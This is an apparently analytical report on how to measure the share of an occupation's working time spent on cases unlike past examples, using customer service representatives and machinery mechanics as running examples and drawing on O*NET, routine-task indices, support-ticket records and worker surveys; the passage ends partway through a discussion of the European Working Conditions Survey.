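# Measuring how much of each occupation requires novelty beyond past examples

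## What counts as work beyond past examples

Economists who forecast the effect of AI on employment usually divide each occupation into tasks and ask which of the tasks a machine could do. For ordinary software the limit was fairly clear. A programmer had to write down explicit rules, so work that nobody could reduce to rules stayed with people. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from examples instead, and some forecasts therefore put the limit at the edge of what the examples cover. On this view an occupation is safe to the extent that its work goes beyond anything people have done before. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

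1. AI performs well on work that resembles its past examples and worse on work that does not.
2. Every occupation contains some share of work unlike past examples, large in some occupations and small in others.
3. Therefore people will go on doing that share, and its size limits how much of the occupation AI can take over.

The forum post *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* excerpts a March 2026 podcast interview in which Howard, an early developer of LLMs, argues that they are good at combining things people have already written down. There is so much writing that these combinations go a long way, but Howard says the models fail abruptly outside it. Several times a day, in research work, Howard sees a model go from very clever to "worse than stupid" once the conversation moves beyond familiar material. Howard compares this to fitting a curve to points on a graph, where the curve can shoot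 off in any direction past the last point. This is one researcher's experience with the models of early 2026, and it does not show where later models would start to fail.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models the same idea mathematically. Tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the correct answer at "knowledge points" scattered along it. Between these points the correct answer drifts randomly, and the AI can only interpolate. For a task in a gap of length L, the expected squared error is the distance to the point on the left times the distance to the point on the right, divided by L. This error is zero at a knowledge point and L/4 in the middle of the gap.

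Gans illustrates the consequences with a bridge that has one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long one, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres over the whole walk. Similarly, AI users meet its weak regions more often than a count of those regions would suggest. This assumes that tasks fall evenly along the line, which they probably don't in most jobs. Customers tend to ask what earlier customers asked, and those questions already have examples. So one has to measure how much of an occupation's work falls in the gaps.

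Gans also treats larger models as bridges with more supports. Doubling the supports shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer span, but the error is halved everywhere, and a user accepts an answer once the error is small enough for the stakes. So even if premise 1 stays true and AI always does worse away from its examples, it may become good enough there to make the conclusion outdated. This would happen sooner where mistakes do less harm.

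The conclusion also requires people to be better than AI at the unfamiliar work, and they may not be. A commenter on *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* points out that humans also do badly outside their own experience, and that this is easy to miss because people's experiences differ so much.

Economists have built the division between familiar and unfamiliar work into models of the firm. In Ide and Talamàs (2023), less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass exceptions to "solvers". *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) examines what happens when AI can handle the exceptions too. Its routine workers apply existing knowledge, and the value of their answers falls linearly with distance from what is known until it reaches zero. Its "geniuses" can work out an exact answer to any question, at a cost that rises with the square of that distance. Labour economists usually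 define routine work more narrowly, as tasks that a person can carry out by following explicit rules.

In this model, when AI geniuses arrive, human geniuses first move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. In the long run, managers send routine questions to the AI too, and routine workers may lose all their work if the AI becomes nearly as efficient as a human genius. Novelty therefore protects only the people who can handle it, and only while AI remains worse at it. Garicano (2025), commenting on the model in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, describes the data so far as mixed.

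### Tasks, cases and records

Customer service representatives are a good running example because forecasters often name them among the first workers AI will replace, and their employers keep records of what customers ask. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that call-centre work was the job to watch. He expected AI to take about 80% of the volume and pass the other 20% to people, who would supervise teams of AIs.

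Epoch AI, a research group, uses the economist David Autor's definition of a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Answering billing queries is a task. A case is one occurrence of a task, such as a particular customer's complaint about paying twice for the same order. Occupational databases such as O\*NET, which the US government maintains, describe tasks, but novelty mostly occurs in individual cases. Customer service representatives have long answered billing queries, yet a new query may still be unlike any before it.

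Case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI, shows most clearly what makes a case novel. A case-based program solves a problem by finding a similar one in memory and adapting its solution. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, bases the method on two assumptions: similar problems have similar solutions, and the same types of problem recur. Where both hold, remembering is an efficient way to work. In one of Leake's examples, a two-year-old repeats an old plan by picking a turning that led to a doughnut the day before. In another, commentators ask whether Bosnia is another Vietnam, so they have to work out whether the old case applies at all.

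Familiarity is a matter of degree, so any measure of novelty needs a cutoff. Here, the record is the stock of past examples against which a case is judged, and a case is novel if nobody could handle it well by reusing or slightly adapting what is in the record. "Slightly" is vague, and no definition will make it fully precise.

Whether a task goes beyond past examples depends on whose examples are counted. When a customer wants to return a gift that someone else bought with a voucher, the request may be new to the trainee who takes the call but familiar to a colleague who has handled it fifty times. An LLM may have been trained on thousands of discussions of gift returns but nothing about this shop's voucher rules. In *Creativity in a nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden similarly distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them, however many people have had them before, from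 ideas that are new in all of history, as far as anyone knows.

Support centres have had to decide in practice which problems count as new. Joslin (2018), a specialist in knowledge management for support teams, describes a system that sorts every closed ticket by its link to the centre's knowledge base, a library of articles on past problems. A ticket that links to an existing article is a known issue. One that led the analyst to write a new article is a new issue, and one with no link is unknown. What an analyst knows but has never written down does not count as known to the organisation. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Analyzing New vs Known*, a guide to the same analysis, defines "known" a little more broadly. It counts a case as known if a correct article existed, whether or not anyone linked to it, and suggests an optional category for things everybody knows but nobody has recorded.

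An AI system's record contains its training data, any documents it can look up and anything the user types in. A company can therefore extend the record without retraining the model, for example by connecting an LLM to its knowledge base. Any case the knowledge base covers is then old to the AI. The AI's record may also include cases missing from the knowledge base, because customers of other companies have written about them. So the share of cases that a support centre logs as new should, if anything, overstate the share that is new to an AI with access to the same articles. This inference fails where the articles are too terse for anyone without the staff's background to apply, and it doesn't cover work that leaves no articles.

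### How finely to describe a case

Any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so the measured share of novel work depends on the grain, meaning how finely the analyst describes cases before deciding whether two are of the same kind. The same week of customer calls could yield a novelty share near 100% or near zero. Every call is new if the description includes the customer's name, invoice, grievance and date, but hardly any call has been new for decades if the description is just "billing query".

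Some disagreements about how repetitive a job is come from describing its tasks at different levels of detail. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy says of call-centre work that "every task looks similar", with a conversation of ten minutes or more followed by a change to some database entries. That description is fair at his level of detail. Joslin classifies tickets by the specific problem and its fix, so one analyst whom Joslin presents as following the process properly logs about 20% of tickets as new issues.

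How finely we compare cases also causes trouble for the claim about AI performance. Howard grants that LLMs can combine things that never appeared together in training. A commenter on *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* asks what could fall outside the training data if it includes everything anyone has written and every recombination of it. The commenter adds that one can always say after a failure that the model went outside its training data, but this explains nothing unless one could have predicted the failure. Other commenters argue the opposite, that if cases are compared on enough features at once, every case lies outside the data in some respect. The claim therefore cannot be wrong under the coarsest comparison, and under the finest it implies that AI would fail at everything.

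Leake describes judging similarity by whether the old solution would adapt to the new problem, since most features of a case make no difference to what one should do about it. By this test, two calls are of the same kind if the answer to one, with small changes, settles the other. The colour of the customer's router wouldn't matter, but the version of its software might. The work itself then determines how finely to divide the cases. A person who knows the work can also sort them before any AI has tried them, which answers the complaint about explaining failures after the fact.

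People still have to sort the cases, and they will not agree at first. The Consortium for Service Innovation recommends that two or three experts for each product area work through some examples together and then classify a random 10–20% of recently closed cases. It describes practicing together as critical and warns that the categories always need some discussion. Some cases will still be hard to classify, such as a call with five familiar steps and one that nobody has seen before.

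### The novelty share as a sum

The novelty share of an occupation is the proportion of its working time that goes to novel cases. If an occupation has n tasks, then

N = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where wᵢ is the share of working time that goes to task i and pᵢ is the probability that a case of task i is novel.

Suppose a representative spends half the week on orders and bills, where 5% of cases are novel, 30% on technical faults, where 30% are, and 20% on writing up notes, where 2% are. The novelty share is 0.025 + 0.09 + 0.004, or about 12%. Three quarters of it comes from the technical faults. A colleague with the same job title who never handles faults would have a much lower share. (The numbers are invented.)

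The probability pᵢ should refer to the share of time, not the share of cases. Joslin notes that new issues tend to take longer to investigate and resolve. If 20% of tickets are new and each takes three times as long as a known one, new tickets take up 43% of the time (0.6/(0.6 + 0.8)). Counting tickets can therefore badly understate the share that matters for employment.

Joslin writes that 65–85% of tickets in mature support centres should be known issues. The rest are a mix of new issues and tickets that nobody linked to an article, and the unlinked tickets reflect poor record-keeping as much as novelty. One analyst in Joslin's example rarely finds an existing article, probably because they don't search for one, and so logs many "new" issues that are likely duplicates.

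The other hazard is that automation changes the novelty share. When a company lets customers look up known issues, new issues become a larger part of what reaches the staff. If 20 of 100 tickets are new and self-service removes 40 of the 80 known ones, the new share rises from 20% to 33%, even though the number of new issues is the same and the staff have 40 fewer tickets. A high novelty share may therefore mean that automation has already displaced much of the work.

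The kinds of evidence on novelty at work supply different parts of the sum.

| Evidence | What it can supply | Whose record it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational databases | The list of tasks, and rough weights wᵢ from ratings such as importance | None |
| Worker surveys | An impression of N as a whole, seldom task by task | The worker's own experience |
| Ratings by experts or language models | A judgement of pᵢ from a description of the task | Often unstated |
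| Records of real cases | A count from which to estimate pᵢ, for tasks that leave records | The organisation's files |
| Tests of AI systems | Neither wᵢ nor pᵢ, but how much worse AI does on unfamiliar cases | The AI system's training data, which outsiders can seldom inspect |

An estimate of N for a whole occupation has to combine several of these measures, which rarely use the same records or the same level of detail. For example, a survey of trainees and a count of knowledge-base articles can produce very different estimates for the same calls, even if both are correct.

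### Difficulty, rarity and other lookalikes

Several properties of work tend to accompany novelty, and a questionnaire or a rating scale can easily pick up one of them instead.

A task's difficulty is separate from its novelty, though the two are easy to confuse. Few programmers could write a C compiler, the program that turns code in the C language into instructions for a machine. Anthropic's Claude wrote one in another language, Rust, without access to any compiler's source code, and the result looked like original work. In *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, Howard argues that it was not, because compilers built on the work of the engineer Chris Lattner appear many times in the training data. Claude's compiler repeats a design choice from Lattner's work that he now considers a mistake and says no other compiler shares. The job was hard but familiar relative to Claude's past examples. A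 new task can also be easy, as when a help desk representative on the morning of a product launch gets a question that no customer has asked before and answers it in a minute by reading the box.

Rare problems have often been solved before. In Joslin's system, each article has a counter that goes up whenever an analyst reuses it. An article that someone needs once in three years describes a problem that is rare but already known. By contrast, a fault in this morning's software update may bring in four hundred calls before lunch. The first call is novel, but once an analyst has solved the problem and written the article, the rest are not, even if the problem feels new to the callers.

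The novelty share concerns whether the problem is new, while creativity describes the response. Cognitive science usually defines creativity as a solution or other outcome that is both novel and effective (Benedek, 2026, *Creativity*). A representative can write an inventive apology for an ordinary late parcel, or handle an unprecedented fault without inventing anything, by sending it to the engineers.

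Tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words (Polanyi's paradox), is harder to separate from novelty. An industrial machinery mechanic who recognises a worn bearing by its sound for the two-hundredth time may be unable to explain how, but the case is familiar. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scores about 19,000 O\*NET tasks separately for tacit knowledge, the abundance of digital training data, and two other properties. Tacit knowledge correlates negatively with the other three, so tasks that depend on it tend to have little training data.

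That correlation is a reason to distinguish between the two. The sound of the worn bearing is familiar to the mechanic but may still be new to an AI system, because nobody recorded it. In that case, the lack of recordings protects the mechanic. An employer can use microphones to make those recordings, but can't record a fault that has never occurred.

Messy working conditions can also keep people in a job whose cases are mostly familiar. In his conversation with Patel, Karpathy gives the example of radiology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would lose their jobs to image recognition, but the profession kept growing even as the software became very good. Karpathy explains this by saying that the job is messy, with many sides to it and patients to deal with, which can be true even when the scans are routine. Call centres have a milder version of the same messiness.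 A refund may be standard, but the order is in one system, the payment is in another, and the customer has already explained the problem to two other people. One commenter on *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* attributes most failures of current LLMs to this sort of gap in the model's information about the situation, and finds that the same model does very well once someone supplies what is missing.

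## Occupational databases and measures of routine work

Estimating an occupation's novelty share first requires a list of its tasks and a rough idea of how working time divides among them. Researchers studying American jobs nearly always start from O\*NET. In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) examined 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used it.

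O\*NET has no rating of how often a worker meets something new. It does have several items that sound similar, and economists have used it and its predecessor to build indices of routine work. I think it is mostly wrong to read a low score on such an index as a high novelty share, and doing so is more misleading for AI than it was for earlier software.

### How O\*NET and its predecessor describe a job

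The US Department of Labor first published the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT) in 1939 to help employment offices match people with vacancies. Government analysts watched people at work and wrote a short description and a set of ratings for each job. They rated finger dexterity on a five-step scale by comparing the ability the job required with that of the working population. For some other traits, they only marked whether the job required them.

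O\*NET, which replaced the DOT in the late 1990s, has far fewer occupations. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) draws 12,374 detailed occupations from the 1977 edition of the DOT and 974 from the 2018 release of O\*NET. An O\*NET occupation has more tasks on average (about 21, against 9 in the DOT), but it also covers a wider range of jobs. Industrial machinery mechanics, for example, include loom fixers, sewing machine repairers and adjusters of automatic bowling pinsetters. O\*NET gives a loom fixer and a pinsetter adjuster the same scores, even though a jam that the adjuster clears every week could baffle the loom fixer.

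Workers in each occupation fill in O\*NET's questionnaires about their tasks, activities and working conditions. When workers are hard to reach, experts on the occupation answer instead. The samples can be small. In the example in *Task Statements*, which documents O\*NET's file of 18,797 tasks, 26 experts answered questions about the occupation of survey researcher in August 2025. Eight trained occupational analysts score each of 52 abilities, such as originality and finger dexterity, for its importance and the level the job requires.

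O\*NET's questionnaire first asks workers whether they do a task. Those who do rate its importance from 1 to 5 and choose one of seven frequencies. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) lists these as ranging from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more". O\*NET also labels tasks as core or supplementary.

O\*NET adds new data continuously but not for every occupation at once, so two scores in the same release can come from different years. It first used workers' answers directly in November 2003, for just over 50 of its more than 950 occupations.

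The weights wᵢ in the novelty share should measure time, but none of these ratings does. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which studies AI agent configurations on GitHub, weights each task by its average importance, a common practice. This understates the differences between tasks, because importance scores can't vary by more than a factor of five. For example, O\*NET lists 13 tasks for customer service representatives. If talking to customers scored 5 and the other twelve tasks scored 3 each, its weight would be 5/41, or 12%, even if it filled most of the day.

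O\*NET's frequency ratings can't be converted into working time, because O\*NET doesn't collect data on how long each occurrence of a task lasts. A worker who checks every hour that a refund went through does so about 2,000 times in a working year, but each check may take only thirty seconds. An annual review of the returns policy may take a week.

Researchers sometimes use frequency to decide which tasks to study at all. *Future of Work with AI Agents* kept only computer-based tasks that workers do more than monthly, among other conditions, which left 2,131 tasks out of 18,796. That makes sense for a study of everyday work with AI. It would be a poor way to prepare an estimate of novelty, because a task that comes up twice a year gives workers few past cases to draw on. (Some of those rare tasks are thoroughly familiar, of course, such as closing the annual accounts.)

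### The items closest to novelty

Five O\*NET items come closest to the idea of work beyond past examples. The table below shows them for the two occupations this report follows, customer service representatives and industrial machinery mechanics. The rankings and percentages come from each occupation's page on O\*NET OnLine, the database's public website. Two scores come from the *Customer Service Representatives* and *Industrial Machinery Mechanics* pages on Virginia Career VIEW, a state careers site that uses a scale of 0 to 100. I converted them back to O\*NET's scale of 1 to 5.

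| O\*NET item | Customer service representatives | Industrial machinery mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking creatively | Not listed | 3.5 out of 5; 14th of 26 activities |
| Originality | Not listed | Not listed |
| Making decisions and solving problems | 10th of 22 activities | 1st of 26 activities |
| Importance of repeating same tasks | 4.6 out of 5; 63% answer "extremely important" | Not listed |
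| Freedom to determine tasks, priorities and goals | 31% answer "limited freedom" | 37% answer "some freedom" |

The last item appears to be the current name for what O\*NET long called "structured versus unstructured work". O\*NET's summary reports show only the most important items (O\*NET, 2018), so "Not listed" means a lower rating rather than zero.

As one would expect, representatives repeat themselves and have little say over their work, while mechanics solve problems. Representatives score far above the average for repetition, which is 3.26 across 894 occupations according to Singulariki's *Importance of Repeating Same Tasks*, an unofficial guide to O\*NET data. Mechanics score only slightly above the average for creative thinking, which is 3.38 according to Singulariki's *Thinking Creatively*.

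But each item is a flawed measure of novelty. The repetition item is a rating of how important continuous, repetitive activities, such as key entry or checking entries in a ledger, are to the job. A customer service representative who types notes during every call can truthfully answer "extremely important", whatever the customers are calling about. A high rating therefore shows that repetitive activities are important to the job, but not whether the problems the worker handles are new.

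Thinking creatively and originality describe the worker's response. O\*NET's definition of the first includes artistic contributions, and its most widespread activity is creating visual designs or displays, so a designer laying out a fortieth supermarket leaflet would score well. Singulariki's *Originality* reports that originality, the ability to come up with unusual or clever ideas, matters in 395 of the 894 occupations. But diagnosing an unfamiliar fault on a production line may require patience and a voltmeter more than a clever idea.

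"Making decisions and solving problems" is probably the best of the five, but it doesn't distinguish a problem the worker has solved two hundred times from one nobody has seen. Freedom to set one's own tasks is even less closely related to novelty. Only 31% of representatives gave the answer in the table, and the differences among their answers may have as much to do with their managers as with their customers.

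O\*NET defines the representative's job as giving "basic or scripted information" in response to routine inquiries, with some handling of general complaints. One of the 13 tasks is to refer unresolved grievances to other departments for investigation, so much of the novel work that arrives by telephone may be done by people in other occupations. Mechanics, by contrast, diagnose faults themselves, using test results, error messages and operators' accounts. These task descriptions show where novel cases could arise but not how often they do, so the probabilities pᵢ have to come from another source.

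### What economists mean by routine

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out to explain why computers had raised demand for some workers and lowered it for others. Because ordinary software can only follow explicit rules, they separated routine tasks, which follow such rules, from non-routine ones. They also divided each group into cognitive and manual tasks, and chose a rating from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT) as a proxy for each resulting type.

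| | Cognitive | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. *Rating: working to set limits, tolerances or standards* | Sorting, repetitive assembly. *Rating: finger dexterity* |
| **Non-routine** | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing. *Ratings: mathematics required; direction, control and planning* | Cleaning buildings, driving a truck. *Rating: eye-hand-foot coordination* |

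In their model, computers replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive at non-routine cognitive ones. As computing gets cheaper, employers buy more of it, and workers move towards the tasks that computers can't do. Cleaning and truck driving change little, because computers of that era didn't do such work or help much with it.

In American data from 1960 to 1998, industries that adopted computers faster also moved faster from routine tasks, both cognitive and manual, to non-routine cognitive ones, consistent with the model. Autor, Levy and Murnane calculated that these shifts could explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from task changes within occupations that kept the same name.

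Ten years later, Autor and David Dorn turned the ratings into a single number, the routine task intensity index, in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013). They averaged the two routine ratings into a routine score and the two non-routine cognitive ratings into an "abstract" score, and kept eye-hand-foot coordination as the manual score. Each score runs from 0 to 10. The index is

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

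Suppose an occupation scores 7 for working to set standards and 5 for finger dexterity, so that its routine score is 6. Its manual score is 1.5 and its abstract score is 2. Then RTI = ln 6 − ln 1.5 − ln 2 = 1.79 − 0.41 − 0.69 = 0.69. (The scores are invented, with a clerical job in mind.)

The same formula can be written as ln(routine / (manual × abstract)). An occupation with a manual score near zero therefore gets a very large index whatever its routine score, so Autor and Dorn had to set a floor under the lowest manual scores. Doubling all three scores lowers the index by 0.69, so a job that demands more of everything comes out as less routine. RTI is useful for ranking occupations, but analysts cannot convert it into a share of working time. An occupation with an index of 0.69 might have a novelty share of 2% or 20%.

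### How well the index works

Finger dexterity is the oddest part of the index. In 1977 it was a reasonable sign of repetitive handwork, since many people with quick fingers assembled small parts or operated office machines. But it is just as useful for work that varies from case to case, such as surgery. O\*NET's analysts rate it second among the abilities of industrial machinery mechanics. Virginia Career VIEW gives it 72 out of 100, the same as problem sensitivity, the ability to tell when something is wrong. It isn't among the 11 abilities that O\*NET OnLine lists for customer service representatives.

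On this rating, the mechanic has the more routine job, even though solving problems is the mechanic's most important activity and repetition is among the representative's most prominent working conditions. The rating for set standards may push the full index the other way, because accuracy matters a great deal in customer service. But finger dexterity makes up half of the routine score. If the clerical workers in the example above began dictating their notes, and their finger dexterity score fell from 5 to 1, their routine score would drop to 4 and the index would fall from 0.69 to 0.29, even though customers would be asking the same questions as before.

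Daron Acemoglu and Autor, in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011), built a newer set of measures from O\*NET that does not use finger dexterity. Their measure of routine cognitive work combines the importance of repeating the same tasks and of being exact with how structured the job is. Customer service representatives score high on all three. This measure is closer to what most people mean by routine, but it mixes repetition with a lack of discretion, and a job can have one without the other.

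*The Routine Content of Occupations* (Luca Marcolin, Sébastien Miroudot and Mariagrazia Squicciarini, 2016), an OECD paper, bases its measure on discretion alone. It uses an international survey of adults and counts a job as routine if the worker has little freedom to plan the work or change the order of tasks. Its ranking of occupations differs from one based on routine task intensity (RTI), as expected, since the two measures rest on such different questions. Discretion also differs from novelty. An emergency call handler has almost no control over the order of the work but may hear something new on every shift, while a freelance bookkeeper can work in any order and at any hour on accounts that may be much the same every month. German surveys measure novelty more directly by asking workers about unforeseen problems.

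All of these measures also give everyone in an occupation the same score. In *Work from Home*, Nestoriak and Oh (2026) used task descriptions from a government survey of job requirements and found that tasks vary meaningfully between jobs in the same occupation. A customer service representative at an electricity company may investigate whether a cold winter explains a large bill, while one at a clothing retailer mostly processes returns.

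Scores also become outdated as the work within an occupation changes. *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2017) measured the content of occupations from the text of job advertisements between 1960 and 2000. Changes within occupations contributed at least as much to the decline of routine tasks as the movement of workers between occupations. An index that fixes each occupation's score in 1977 leaves out the changes within occupations. An occupation's score would stay the same even if computers took over the easy cases and left people the hard ones.

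### Polanyi's paradox and learning from examples

The deeper difficulty is the definition of routine, which better data would not fix. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Most people can recognise a friend's face, but few could explain how in enough detail for a stranger to pick the friend out of a crowd. Autor later named the obstacle that such knowledge posed for programmers "Polanyi's paradox". It applied even to tasks that seemed simple to the people who did them.

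This explains why truck driving counts as non-routine in the 2003 grid, even though a driver may cover the same road every night. Nobody could state rules for everything a driver does on seeing a cyclist wobble. In this literature, "routine" does not refer to how often the work recurs.

Machine learning removes the need to write explicit rules for a task. Engineers give a program many examples of the task, along with the right answers or some other signal of success, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. A task without explicit rules can therefore still be open to automation if there are enough examples of it. Legal writing and medical diagnosis were model cases of non-routine work in 2003, and both have produced enormous quantities of text.

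Four requests to a customer service department show how far the two ideas diverge:

- A customer wants a refund on an unworn coat within the 30-day limit. There is an explicit rule, and there are thousands of past cases.
- A customer asks what a call abroad will cost under a tariff that took effect this morning. There is an explicit rule but there are no past cases.
- A customer sends four rambling paragraphs, and somebody has to work out what they want. Nobody can state the rules for doing this, but examples are plentiful.
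- A customer reports a fault that last night's software update caused. There are no rules for it yet and no past cases.

A measure of routine work groups the refund with the tariff, because ordinary software can handle both. If AI depends on examples, the refund should be grouped with the rambling message instead. An employer can also give an AI system the new tariff to read, or let it use the billing software, so the new fault is the only case the system would clearly be unable to handle. Handling such faults is one part, possibly a small one, of what economists call non-routine work.

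The difficulty of interpreting a rambling message also helps explain why customer service jobs survived earlier automation. The United States still had about 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024, according to O\*NET OnLine. Once a representative knew what the customer wanted, the answer was often in a script of explicit rules. Companies replaced some of this work with telephone menus and web forms, which made customers choose from fixed options. But no programmer could write rules for understanding whatever a caller might say. Large language models are trained on examples to interpret what people say, so they do well at the part of the job that earlier software couldn't do.

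Polanyi's paradox still makes some work hard to automate, such as a mechanic's diagnosis of a worn bearing by its sound, where both rules and recorded examples are scarce. Jobs that consist of text and speech produce recorded examples as people do them, so a high score for non-routine work is much weaker evidence that those jobs are hard to automate.

The older indices can therefore be misleading in forecasts about AI. An occupation can score low on routine intensity because a large share of its cases are novel, because its cases are familiar but nobody knows how to codify them, or even because it has a high rating for mathematics. Researchers who build exposure scores on O\*NET, from Frey and Osborne onwards, avoid the routine index by judging directly what machines can do, but most still take O\*NET's list of tasks as given.

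### Tasks that the lists leave out

That list may be incomplete, and if it mostly leaves out irregular work, any novelty share based on it will be too low. *TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026) tested its completeness by asking workers. Phil Lewis, a co-author, works at the centre that develops O\*NET. The system interviewed 132 people in six occupations about their everyday work, standardised their answers, and merged them into statements for each occupation.

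Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* that the interviews produced 2,726 task descriptions, which the researchers condensed into 202 statements. O\*NET's analysts accepted all 202 for the purposes of the research, and another 318 workers rated their relevance and importance. Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing description.

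The researchers then compared both lists with tasks reported by workers whose interviews had not been used to build TaskNet. TaskNet covered 89% of these tasks, and O\*NET covered 79%. Part of the gain must come from TaskNet's greater length, since O\*NET lists 118 tasks for the same occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). TaskNet matched only 75% of those 118, so the interviews used to build it also left out about thirty tasks that O\*NET included.

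The coverage figures allow a rough check of whether the tasks missing from O\*NET are the irregular ones. The 79 new statements make up 39% of TaskNet's list. O\*NET failed to cover 21% of what the held-out workers reported, and TaskNet failed to cover 11%, so the new statements account for between 10% and 21% of the reports. Workers therefore mention a typical missing task less often than a typical task that O\*NET lists. Job advertisements seem to hardly mention the missing tasks, since EconoTimes gives coverage of advertisements as 72.5% for TaskNet and 70.2% for O\*NET.

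This fits the idea that O\*NET leaves out less common work, but less common work need not be novel. A duty could be rare in the interviews because only a few workplaces have it, even if people there do it every day. The best-described examples are of this kind. EconoTimes cites five tasks that the adoption of AI created or reshaped, including writing prompts, evaluating AI systems and reviewing AI-generated legal material. These tasks were new to the database, but writing prompts is ordinary work for a software engineer who has done it every day for two years.

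The method would also tend to filter out novel cases. It merges many workers' accounts of everyday work into general statements, so an incident that happened once to one person either disappears or becomes an instance of something like "resolve unusual complaints". A longer list of tasks can show more places where novelty might occur without showing how often it does.

When the researchers switched from O\*NET's task list to their own, estimated AI exposure rose for some occupations and fell for others. This also suggests that O\*NET did not consistently overlook the work that is hardest for AI, because adding that work should have lowered exposure nearly everywhere. An occupation's exposure is normally an average over its tasks, so the effect of adding tasks depends on whether they are more or less exposed than the existing ones. For example, if an occupation has 20 equally weighted tasks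 with an average exposure of 0.5, adding 14 tasks that average 0.2 lowers its exposure to 0.38, while adding 14 that average 0.8 raises it to 0.62. Six occupations are too few to settle the matter, and some of the changes may come from the 58 refined descriptions.

Even if the tasks missing from the list involve much more novelty than the listed ones, including them would change the estimated novelty share only moderately. Suppose the missing tasks take up 20% of working time, and novel cases take up 30% of the time spent on them, compared with 10% for the listed tasks. The true novelty share would then be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%, instead of the 10% estimated from the list alone. If the 10% figure for the listed tasks were a guess, and the real figure could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, the overall share with the same missing tasks could be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

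## What workers say about new and unforeseen problems

A fuller list of tasks would still leave the probabilities pᵢ unknown. The people who handle the cases are an obvious source of estimates. Researchers have asked workers about unfamiliar problems for decades, mostly to learn how to organise work or design better jobs. The best of these questions come closer to measuring novelty than anything in O\*NET. But very few of the answers can be converted into a share of working time, and the choice of question can reverse the ranking of two occupations.

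### Exceptions, and how people deal with them

The basic idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who classified work by two properties in *A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations* (1967). The first is the number of exceptions, meaning cases that the worker finds unfamiliar. The second is whether there is a known, logical way to search for a solution when an exception comes up. Perrow called problems analysable if there is. For other problems, people fall back on judgement, experience and guesswork.

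Together, the two properties define four kinds of work. The table also includes the four customer requests from the discussion of Polanyi's paradox, and they fit these kinds fairly well.

| | Few exceptions | Many exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysable** | "Routine", such as making screws and bolts. *Request: a refund within the 30-day limit* | "Engineering", such as building heavy machinery. *Request: the cost of a call under this morning's tariff* |
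| **Not analysable** | "Craft", such as making specialty glass. *Request: four rambling paragraphs* | "Nonroutine", such as aerospace. *Request: a fault from last night's software update* |

What economists call routine depends mainly on how easily problems can be analysed, while novelty depends mainly on how many exceptions arise. But counting exceptions would overstate the novelty share, because an unfamiliar problem can have a familiar method. A representative who has never seen a certain error message may work down a checklist that engineers wrote for unknown errors, and that checklist is in the record of past examples. The clearest novel cases are exceptions that are also hard to analyse.

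Michael Withey, Richard Daft and William Cooper turned Perrow's two properties into a questionnaire in *Measures of Perrow's Work Unit Technology* (1983), using the better items from earlier attempts. To measure exceptions, they asked workers "How repetitious are your duties?" and "To what extent would you say your work is routine?" To measure analysability, they asked to what extent there is "a clearly known way to do the major types of work" and how much workers can rely on established procedures.

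Workers usually take "routine" to mean repetitive rather than reducible to explicit rules. This is a problem for most studies of automation, but it helps when measuring novelty. However, the survey items mostly concern duties, and repetitive duties can still include novel cases.

The Work Design Questionnaire, which Frederick Morgeson and Stephen Humphrey published in 2006, gets down to individual problems. Workers rate their agreement with four statements about problem solving on a five-point scale:

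- "The job involves solving problems that have no obvious correct answer."
- "The job requires me to be creative."
- "The job often involves dealing with problems that I have not met before."
- "The job requires unique ideas or solutions to problems."

The third statement is among the most direct survey questions on novelty. The other three concern ambiguity and the worker's response, but researchers usually average all four. Suppose a mechanic rates the statements 3, 2, 4 and 2, and a graphic designer rates them 4, 5, 2 and 5. The designer's average is 4.0 and the mechanic's is 2.75, although the mechanic reports meeting unfamiliar problems more often. The third answer alone is therefore a better measure of novelty than the average, even though a single item is noisier.

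### Learning new things and solving long problems

Neither questionnaire comes with regular national figures. But Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, covers whole workforces in its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, with 36,644 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries. Interviewers ask whether a person's main job generally involves "solving unforeseen problems on your own" and whether it involves "learning new things".

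In the 2010 round, roughly four in five EU workers said yes to the first item, so it can't distinguish occupations very well. It also doesn't show whether the problems come up every hour or twice a year.

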